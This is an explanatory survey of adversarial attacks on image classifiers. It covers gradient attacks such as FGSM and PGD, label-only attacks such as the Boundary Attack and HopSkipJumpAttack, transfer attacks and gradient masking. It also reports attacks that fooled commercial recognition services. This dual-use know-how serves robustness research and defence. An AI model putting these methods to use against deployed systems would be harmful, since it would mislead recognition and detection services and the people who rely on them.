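# Adversarial attacks that use only a model's decisions, and the transfer of adversarial examples between models, including quantized and compressed ones

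## What an attacker can see, and why it matters

An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to a machine-learning model's input to cause an error. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too faint for a person to notice, but speech recognition, malware detection and face recognition have the same weakness. The earliest attacks on neural networks relied on full knowledge of the model, which someone attacking a deployed system from outside seldom has. An outside attacker can instead send inputs and read the model's decisions, or develop the change on a different model and then try it on the target. Deployed models are often compressed copies with lower-precision numbers or fewer weights, and a change that fools the original may or may not fool the copy.

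### The boundary and the push

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input is a row of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Most neural classifiers compute a confidence score for every label and return the label with the highest score. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) write the scores as $f(x)_i$ and the decision as $c(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$. Much of the difficulty of attacking a model from outside comes from seeing the decision $c(x)$ but not the scores $f(x)_i$.

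If an image had only two numbers instead of 150,528, every image would be a dot on a sheet of paper. The cats might be on the left and the dogs on the right, separated by a line, called the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. If a cat's dot is one millimeter from the line and an attacker moves it two millimeters to the right, the classifier returns "dog", though a person still sees a cat. The moved dot is an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has a similar sketch, with a small square around each dot that contains all the images the attacker may use. A line that separates the dots perfectly can still cut through these squares.

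In the two-dimensional sketch, a random push has a fair chance of crossing a nearby line, but in a space of thousands of dimensions the chance is very small. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example", showed this on MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Changes chosen by optimization, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the push therefore matters far more than its size, and what an attacker can see of the model determines how they look for a direction that works.

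### How much change counts as small

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Measuring it takes a norm, and two norms dominate. For a perturbation $\delta$ with one entry per number in the image,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm gives the overall size of the change, and the L-infinity norm gives the largest change to any single number.

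Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and the same budget is then written as about 0.031.

The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. If the attacker moves all 150,528 values of a photograph by the full 8 levels, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is about 12. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 255, both norms are 1, which is a much smaller L2 norm but an L-infinity norm about 32 times the budget. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), cautioned that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

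Budgets also differ between lines of research, which matters when comparing success rates. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the full pixel range on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes. They allowed 0.3 of the range on MNIST, whose digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under much larger changes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that carry over from one model to another and follows the common practice of allowing 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 figure.

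Some attacks limit the size of the change in advance and are measured by how often they succeed within that limit. Others require a wrong label and are measured by how small a change achieves it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the second way, as finding the smallest $\|r\|_2$ for which the classifier gives $x + r$ a chosen label $l$. Most decision-only attacks also minimize the change, so their results are distances, while results for transfer attacks are usually percentages.

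An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, and a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, an untargeted attack on a photograph of a bagel succeeds if the model labels it anything but "bagel", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the chosen label, such as "piano". Targeted attacks are strictly harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that they are also a more meaningful test on datasets with many similar classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error.

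### With the weights in hand

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which rises as the model's score for the true label $y$ falls (the loss is typically minus the logarithm of that score). The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the image $x$. A single forward and backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 slopes for a 224 × 224 colour image.

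The simplest use of it is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the L-infinity budget. Each color value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why such a crude step works. If the sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. For a 224-by-224 color photograph and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 4,700 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size has an expected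 effect of zero, because its contributions mostly cancel. The team argued that neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one FGSM step made a shallow classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%.

Over a longer distance the linear approximation wears out: the slopes measured at the original image no longer hold at the altered one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, measures them again after every small step:

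$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels each under a budget of 8. A red value that starts at 120 and is pushed upward at every step goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. Seven steps could cover 14 levels, so a value that first moves in the wrong direction has some steps left to reverse. The team started each run from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. With one step and no random start, PGD reduces to FGSM. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

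An attacker who has the right gradients does much better with several steps than with one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, single-step FGSM fooled a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images, and a ten-step attack without a random start fooled it on 99.6%. The gap is smaller for a network that has had adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

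### With less than the weights

Take the weights away and the attack becomes black-box. The attacker can no longer calculate the gradient, but may be able to measure it. A score-based attacker sends the target an input, reads back the confidence scores, and repeats; each such exchange is one query. Raising one number in the image by a small amount $h$, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the scores gives an estimate of one slope:

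$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That costs two queries per number, or 301,056 queries for one complete gradient of the photograph above. Practical attacks economize, for example by probing a limited set of random directions and averaging the results. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also describes a way to do without gradient estimates: make a random change, keep it if the score of the correct class drops, discard it otherwise.

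A decision-based attacker sees only the final answer, such as the top label; papers also call this setting hard-label or label-only. The formula above fails here because small changes to an image rarely change its label. If the attacker nudges one pixel of an ordinary cat photograph up and then down, both queries return "cat", so the difference is zero, as it is almost everywhere except at the decision boundary. The attacker can still learn which side of the boundary an image lies on, and this is enough to locate the boundary along a line. The attacker starts with the original image and any image that gets a different label, queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate a crossing to about a thousandth of the line's length. Finding the direction in which the boundary is closest is much harder and takes most of the queries.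 The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For the label-only setting, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still call the number of queries a major obstacle to practical use.

In the remaining case, the attacker has no access to the target while making the adversarial image. A transfer attacker runs FGSM, PGD or a refinement of them on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then submits the resulting image to the target. This uses exact gradients, but they are the surrogate's rather than the target's. The attack works only because different networks tend to share adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues observed even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

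These categories overlap in practice. An attacker can query the target to train a surrogate that imitates it, so Li and colleagues classify transfer attacks as decision-based. Wang and colleagues classify them separately, as attacks that need no interaction with the target. Xu and colleagues use a surrogate's gradients to guide a search based on the labels the target returns. NIST adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

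### Masked gradients and compressed models

Even an attacker with the weights can lack a usable gradient. This happens under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although small harmful perturbations still exist. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues described the problem in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Against one defended network, FGSM failed when they used the network's own gradients but succeeded when they built the attack on an undefended surrogate. Athalye and colleagues later found that 7 of 9 defenses accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on a form of masking. One warning sign on their list is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more, and so should do at least as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*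 (2024) traces another defense's apparent strength to a loss surface so spiky that following the slope doesn't help the attacker.

Rounding can also make gradients useless, because a rounded function is flat between its jumps. Quantization, a common way to compress a model, uses rounding to store or compute the model's numbers with fewer bits. The number of bits is called the bit width. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, while quantization-aware training trains the model with the rounding in place. Two other ways to compress a model are pruning, which sets a share of its weights to zero, and distillation, which trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce its outputs. The 8 in "8-bit network" is the bit width of the model's numbers and is unrelated to the 8 in an attack budget of 8/255, which limits the attacker's change to the image to 8 levels.

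### The case for studying decisions alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the label-only attacker is the one most relevant to deployed systems. Autonomous cars and commercial recognition services act on a decision or report one, but they rarely expose confidence scores, let alone gradients. Transfer attacks can work without either, but Brendel and his colleagues say they require a cumbersome surrogate model and information about the training data. A decision-based attack needs neither. They add that defenders can train a model to resist transfer attacks, whereas masking its gradients should do little to stop a decision-based one. The attacker must still be able to query arbitrary inputs and know at least one altered input, however different from the original, that the model already gets wrong. To show that such an attacker could succeed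 against large networks, they introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk that uses only the target's labels. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also describes the decision-based threat model as the most practical one, on the same grounds. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) favors transfer attacks instead, because real attackers often cannot make the many queries that the alternatives require.

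## The Boundary Attack: a random walk guided by labels

FGSM and PGD start at the original image and perturb it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, instead starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. It therefore has an adversarial example from the start, and further queries only make the perturbation smaller.

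For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. The attacker picks every color value at random between 0 and 255, and picks again if the model gives the noise the same label as the original. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start with any image that the model already puts in the target class. To make a tiger cat pass for a dalmatian, the attacker starts with a photograph of a dalmatian. "Dalmatian" is the correct label for that photograph, so "wrong" here means only that the label suits the attacker.

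### One step of the walk

Call the original image $o$, the current image $\tilde{o}$, and the L2 distance between them $d$. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a Gaussian random number for every color value and rescale the whole set to a length of $\delta d$, a small fraction of the distance.
2. Add it to the current image and project the result onto the sphere of radius $d$ around the original. The image has now moved sideways: it is a different picture at the same distance.
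3. Move the image straight toward the original by $\epsilon d$, clipping any color value that leaves the range from 0 to 255. (This $\epsilon$ is a step size, not a perturbation budget.)
4. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the old one and draw again.

The projection may look like a needless complication, since random noise could in principle bring the image closer by luck. In high dimensions it almost never does. Adding noise $\eta$ changes the squared distance to

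$$\|\tilde{o} + \eta - o\|_2^2 = d^2 + 2\,(\tilde{o} - o)\cdot\eta + \|\eta\|_2^2 .$$

The middle term is as often positive as negative, while the last term is always positive and grows with the number of dimensions. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, showed that for large $n$, the chance that noise brings the image closer to the original is at most about $4d^2/(\sigma^2 n^2)$, where $d$ is the length of the current perturbation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of $n$ color values. For a 224-by-224 color photograph and noise a tenth as long as the current perturbation, the chance is less than 0.3%, and the proposal must also stay adversarial. The sphere and the inward step avoid this problem by making every proposal closer to the original than the last accepted image.

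### Two step sizes

The attack adjusts $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ as it goes. To tune $\delta$, it queries the image after the sideways move in step 2, before any inward move. Up close, the decision boundary is nearly flat, so when it runs through the current image, about half of random sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If the share is well below 50%, the step is long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attack shortens $\delta$. If the share is close to 50% or higher, it lengthens $\delta$.

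The attack adjusts the length of the inward step, $\epsilon$, by a similar rule, shortening it if too few inward moves keep the wrong label and lengthening it if very many do. How long $\epsilon$ can be depends on the angle at which the boundary meets the line toward the original. At the point of the boundary nearest the original, that line is perpendicular to the boundary, and every inward move crosses the boundary. So $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero as the walk approaches that point, and Brendel and colleagues treat that as the sign to stop. The point the walk reaches may be the nearest only within its own neighborhood. Ten runs on a single photograph ended at essentially two different perturbations, though both were about equally small.

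### From 229 steps to a million queries

Suppose that every inward step covers 1% of the remaining distance. After $k$ accepted steps the distance is $0.99^k$ times what it was, and a tenfold cut takes

$$k = \frac{\ln 10}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 229 .$$

A walk that starts 100 units away stands at 99 after one accepted step, 98.01 after two, 10 after 229 and 1 after 458.

Rejected proposals also use queries. If half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, and a quarter of the inward moves that follow those also keep it, one proposal in eight is accepted. A proposal that fails at the sideways stage uses one query and any other uses two, so each accepted step takes 12 queries on average, and the tenfold cut takes about 2,750.

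Even that is far too optimistic, because inward steps of 1% soon stop working. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the attacker cares about. Typically only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ of its length, or about 1/388, points that way. A sideways step of 1% of the distance therefore moves the image deeper into the wrong-label region by roughly 0.003% of the distance at best. If the current image already sits on a flat boundary that slants at 45 degrees to the line toward the original, the inward move can be no larger than this. A 1% move is hundreds of times too large, and the model gives the original label again. With inward steps small enough to keep the wrong label, cutting the distance tenfold takes around 89,000 accepted steps instead of 229. Larger steps work early in the walk, when the boundary still runs nearly parallel to the line toward the original,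 so progress is quick at first and then becomes very slow.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, report that the original Boundary Attack code suggests 0.01 for both step sizes. They changed the sideways step to 0.05 and the inward step to 0.002, and the walk got stuck less often. They also dropped the adaptation rule, because below 15,000 queries the success counts were so noisy that adjusting to them did harm. Their version instead shrinks both steps with each consecutive failure and restores them after a success.

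### Against attacks that use gradients

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on three pretrained networks, using 250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They compared it with three white-box attacks: FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary under that assumption, and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, runs a longer gradient-based optimization from several starting points. The table gives the median squared L2 distance per color value, in units of $10^{-7}$, with colors scaled from 0 to 1; smaller distances are better for the attacker.

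| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The square root of such a figure is the typical change per color value. For the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, this is 0.08 of one level on the scale from 0 to 255, far too small to see. If the change were spread evenly over the image, saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase it, because every value would be rounded to a whole level. Figures this small measure how close the boundary is, but reducing them further doesn't help a practical attacker.

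The Boundary Attack uses only labels, yet it found smaller perturbations than the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on all three networks. A white-box attacker should do at least as well, so the Carlini–Wagner attack, run at its default settings, most likely stopped short of the smallest perturbation it could have found. DeepFool found smaller perturbations than both on every network. In the targeted test on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 30% longer than Carlini–Wagner's.

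The attack's drawback was the number of queries it needed. Brendel and colleagues counted forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient, through ResNet-50 and averaged the counts over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

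For an outside attacker, each of those forward passes is a query to someone else's system, subject to any fees and query limits the owner sets.

Most attackers don't need to run the attack to convergence, though. In the dalmatian example, after about 10,000 queries, a person would already clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the model still returned "dalmatian". Brendel and colleagues conclude that very few steps are enough for an almost imperceptible change.

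"Very few" understates how many queries the Boundary Attack needs. When Dong and colleagues ran the untargeted version on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs, the typical change was still 52 levels per color value after 1,000 queries and 17 after 10,000, both visible as noise. It fell to an invisible 1.4 levels after 100,000 queries. Brunner and colleagues tested the targeted version on Inception-v3 and set a threshold for success, an L2 distance equivalent to changing every color value by about 13 levels. The attack got below that threshold for 3% of 1,000 photographs within 1,000 queries and for 33% within 15,000. Their step sizes and starting images, if anything, favored the attack more than the original ones did. So a barely visible change takes perhaps a tenth of the 1.2 million queries, and sometimes a hundredth, but a few hundred queries are not enough.

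### Why masked gradients don't help the defender

Defensive distillation was the leading defense of its day, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that it fell within a year. It depends on a detail in how a classifier turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. With logits $z_i$ and a "temperature" $T$, the probability of label $i$ is

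$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$, say 100, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 at deployment.

During training, softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger in order to produce confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the ten logits on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At $T = 1$ the logits are no longer divided, so softmax gives nearly all the probability to the top label. If the top label leads the runner-up by 5 in an ordinary network, the runner-up still gets a probability of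 about 0.7%. With a lead of 500 it gets about $10^{-217}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so FGSM can't use it to choose a perturbation.

None of this changes the label, because multiplying or dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the largest one the largest. The decision boundary stays where it was, and the Boundary Attack relies only on that boundary. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving it only the top label. FGSM failed on both networks. The Boundary Attack needed perturbations about 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. Even the 50% increase only raises the typical change from 0.6 to 0.9 of a level, so the defended network is still highly vulnerable.

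A white-box attacker can also get around distillation, but must first work out why the gradient attack fails. Carlini and Wagner started with a gradient attack that reached its target on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. They divided the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes, which raised the success rate to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. A decision-only attacker doesn't need this diagnosis, so defenders can also use the Boundary Attack to check whether a model is robust or merely hides its gradients. Brendel and colleagues expected decision-based attacks to cope well with adversarial training and with models that randomize their answers too, but they tested only distillation.

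### Two commercial models

The team then attacked two models from the image-recognition company Clarifai, which they could reach only over the internet. One recognizes more than 500 brands in photographs, and the other recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns a confidence score with each name, but the attack did not use it. The researchers cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels, checked that the model recognized each one correctly, and counted the attack as successful if the model then gave a different name or none.

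The attack worked, though less well than on the research networks. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per color value was around $10^{-7}$, as on ImageNet. For most, it was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, which means that a color value typically changed by 8 to 25 levels and the distance was 100 to 300 times longer than for those few images. Brendel and colleagues describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some images, but most pairs of original and adversarial images as close to indistinguishable.

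This is weak evidence about deployed systems. The paper shows five images for each model, chosen by the researchers, and gives no success rate or query counts. Counting "no name at all" as a success also makes the task easier than making the model name a particular wrong person. The tests do show that someone who knows nothing about the architecture or training data can make a commercial model err through its ordinary interface, which was the point in dispute in 2017.

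### Better guesses

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the Boundary Attack pioneering but extremely inefficient, because it searches blindly. One remedy is to estimate a good direction from the labels, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. The other is to keep sampling at random but from a better distribution, as Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested.

Brunner and colleagues did this with three pieces of outside knowledge. They replaced pixel-by-pixel noise with smooth, cloud-like patterns (Perlin noise), because neighboring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar colors. They concentrated the changes where the current image still differed most from the original. They also biased the random draws toward the gradient of a surrogate model. Within 15,000 queries, the plain attack succeeded on 33% of the photographs. The smooth noise alone raised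 this to 57%, the concentration alone to 44% and the surrogate alone to 38%, while all three together reached 85%. They also got Google's commercial image-labeling service to label a photo of a person as a bear in 346 queries. The perturbation was still visible, though they judged it small enough to fool someone who wasn't looking for it. This is one hand-picked image, but it also shows how flexible a yes-or-no criterion can be, since they accepted any top label containing "bear", provided that no label mentioned a person, a face or skin.

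Dong and colleagues used an evolutionary method that mutates one parent image into one offspring each round and keeps the better of the two. After each success, the method raises the variance of the color values that had changed most, so later mutations favor them. It also searches in a smaller space, mutating an image of 45 by 45 pixels and stretching the result to full size. With 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, the typical change was 3.4 levels, compared with 17 for the Boundary Attack.

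Most of that gain seems to come from the smaller space. In tests on a face recognition model with 10,000 queries, learning the variances and picking out promising pixels together cut the squared distance from $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Adding the smaller search space cut it further, to $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$. This fits with Brunner's result, since a small image stretched to full size is also a smooth pattern. Against a commercial face verification service from Tencent, on ten pairs of faces and with 10,000 queries each, the evolutionary attack needed a typical change of 13 levels to pass one person off as another, compared with 33 for the Boundary Attack.

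In 2026, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, extended the evolutionary approach by replacing the single offspring with a population, usually of 23. Each generation draws candidate perturbations from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by size, counts those that don't change the label as failures, and refits the Gaussian to the best. Testing all 23 candidates would take 23 queries, so while the population is far from the decision boundary, the attack queries only the candidate closest to the original image. As the population gets closer to the boundary, the attack queries about 30% of the candidates, and finally all of them. This allowed 80% more generations with the same number of queries. The attack also starts from the original image instead of noise, and samples more widely until the model mislabels a candidate.

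They gave each attack 30,000 queries on 200 images for each of seven ImageNet networks and measured the area under the curve of distance against queries, so that early progress counts. Averaged over the networks, the area for their attack was 43% lower than for the single-offspring method of Dong and colleagues and 21% lower than for HopSkipJumpAttack. Their attack took 25 seconds per image, against 300 for the single-offspring method, because a graphics processor can evaluate a whole population at once. However, CGBA, an attack that searches along semicircles between the original and the boundary, beat it on VGG-16 and by a factor of two on a vision transformer. HopSkipJumpAttack was also far ahead on three of four networks for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. The comparison did not include the original Boundary Attack. These results show that random search with a well-chosen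 distribution can compete with methods that estimate directions, at least on large images, where searching a smaller image instead helps most.

Other descendants measure the size of a perturbation differently. SparseEvo, which *RLGPA* (2026) places among its forerunners, evolves a mask that marks which pixels to alter, with the goal of altering as few as possible.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to tabular data like credit applications, where a Gaussian step can produce invalid values, such as a marital status of 0.3. Its attack adds Gaussian noise to numerical columns, swaps categories for other valid ones, and rejects anything outside the permitted ranges. It makes increasingly large changes until the label flips, then bisects to find the boundary. Next, it moves one column at a time back toward its original value and, like the Boundary Attack,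 keeps each move only if the label stays wrong. Across eight models and five datasets, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, with at most ten iterations each.

The ten iterations take more than ten queries, since the paper estimates that the last stage alone can take several queries for every column. The attack also ranks the columns with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction. SHAP normally needs many model evaluations, which the iteration counts leave out. The paper also reports success rates without the sizes of the changes, so a reader can't tell whether an applicant's income moved by 1% or by half. The work does add a way to make valid proposals for mixed data, including when the model is a decision tree, which has no useful gradients.

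## HopSkipJumpAttack: estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards a proposed step if the model returns the original label. A failed step is still informative, because its opposite would probably have worked. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful steps. Starting from an image on the decision boundary, it tries a batch of tiny random steps and combines the model's answers to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary.

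### Averaging signed steps

Let $x$ be an image on the boundary and $u_1, \dots, u_B$ random directions of length 1. The attacker queries $x + \delta u_b$ for each of them, where $\delta$ is a small probe size, and records $\phi = +1$ if the result is adversarial and $\phi = -1$ if it is not. The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b .$$

Successful steps go into the average as they are, and failed steps go in reversed.

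Suppose the image consists of only two numbers and the true normal is (0, 1), so any upward step is adversarial. The attacker tries four steps. Two of them, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), are adversarial, and their opposites, (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), are not. Reversing the failures gives the first two steps again, so the signed average is (−0.1, 0.7). Its length is $\sqrt{0.5}$, and the cosine of its angle with the true normal is $0.7/\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.99$, so the estimate is off by about 8 degrees.

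This works in any number of dimensions. Split each step into a part along the normal $n$ and a part $w$ that runs along the boundary, so that $u = \beta n + w$. On a flat boundary the step is adversarial exactly when $\beta$ is positive, and therefore

$$\phi\, u = |\beta|\, n + \mathrm{sign}(\beta)\, w .$$

Over many steps, the first term accumulates because it always points along the normal, while the second cancels out because it is equally likely to point in opposite directions. The normal is also the gradient direction that a white-box attacker would compute for the gap between the two competing labels' scores, which is why Chen and his colleagues call $\hat{g}$ a gradient-direction estimate.

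### Probe size and the baseline

The derivation assumes that $x$ lies exactly on the boundary, but bisection only gets it close, always on the adversarial side. If the probes are too short to cross the boundary, every answer is +1 and $\hat{g}$ is an uninformative average of random directions. Probes that are too long give some wrong signs because the boundary is not flat over that distance.

In $d$ dimensions, a random probe of length $\delta$ typically moves about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal to the decision boundary. For L2 attacks, Chen and colleagues set $\delta = D/d$, where $D$ is the distance to the original image. They bisect until the remaining interval is $D/d^{3/2}$, which is about how far a typical probe moves along the normal. On CIFAR-10, this probe length gave gradient estimates with a higher average cosine with the true gradient than probes 10 or 100 times longer or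 shorter.

For a 224-by-224 photograph at a distance of 10, these probes change each color value by less than a thousandth of one level out of 255. Saving the probed image as an ordinary image file would round these changes away, so the attacker needs an interface that accepts finer values, or must use larger probes and accept a worse estimate.

A correction called the baseline helps when the answers are lopsided. The attack subtracts the average answer $\bar{\phi}$ from each individual one:

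$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi(x + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\right) u_b .$$

If 90 of 100 probes are adversarial, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0.8. Subtracting it gives each success a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of −1.8, so the ten failures count for as much in total as the ninety successes. Without the subtraction, 0.8 times the plain average of the random steps would remain in the estimate as noise. Chen and his colleagues proved that subtracting the baseline reduces the variance once the average answer is further from zero than about $1/\sqrt{B}$, which for 100 probes corresponds to a 55–45 split.

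### The loop

An untargeted attack starts by blending noise into the original until the label changes, and a targeted attack starts from any image in the target class. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. Bisect between the current adversarial image and the original, and keep the adversarial image closest to the boundary.
2. Send $100\sqrt{t}$ probes from there and compute $\hat{g}$.
3. Move along $\hat{g}$ by $D/\sqrt{t}$. If the result is not adversarial, halve the move until it is.

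The next round's bisection moves the image back toward the original and usually meets the boundary at a closer point than before. Suppose the boundary is the horizontal axis of a plane, the original is at (0, −3), and the current image is at (4, 0), a distance of 5. A move of 5 along the true normal leads to (4, 5). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 0), at a distance of 3.35. A second round reduces the distance to 3.11, and the smallest possible distance is 3.

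The L-infinity version moves every color value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $\hat{g}$. Its bisection shrinks a limit on how much each value can change.

### Convergence and the number of dimensions

Chen and his colleagues proved convergence only for an attacker who already knows the true normal. For a two-class model with a sufficiently smooth boundary, steps of $D/t^q$ with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1 lead to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, though this may be only a local minimum. The attack itself uses $q = 1/2$, just outside the proven range, and has to estimate the normal. They proved separately that the estimate's expected direction approaches the true normal as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, with an error of at most a constant times $\delta^2 d^2$.

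The number of queries needed for bisection grows slowly with the size of the image. Narrowing the interval to $D/d^{3/2}$ takes $1.5 \log_2 d$ queries, which is about 15 for an MNIST digit and 26 for a photograph with 150,528 color values. The paper's statement that queries grow logarithmically with dimension applies to the bisection step.

Estimating the normal is far more expensive. The useful part of each signed step has an average length of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, while the noise in an average of $B$ steps has a length of about $1/\sqrt{B}$. When $B$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore roughly

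$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} .$$

For a photograph and 100 probes, the cosine is 0.02, so the estimate is almost at a right angle to the true direction. A cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,400 probes, and a cosine of 0.5 takes about 79,000. To keep the same accuracy, the number of probes must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) proved an error bound of the same form, which holds for any finite number of queries.

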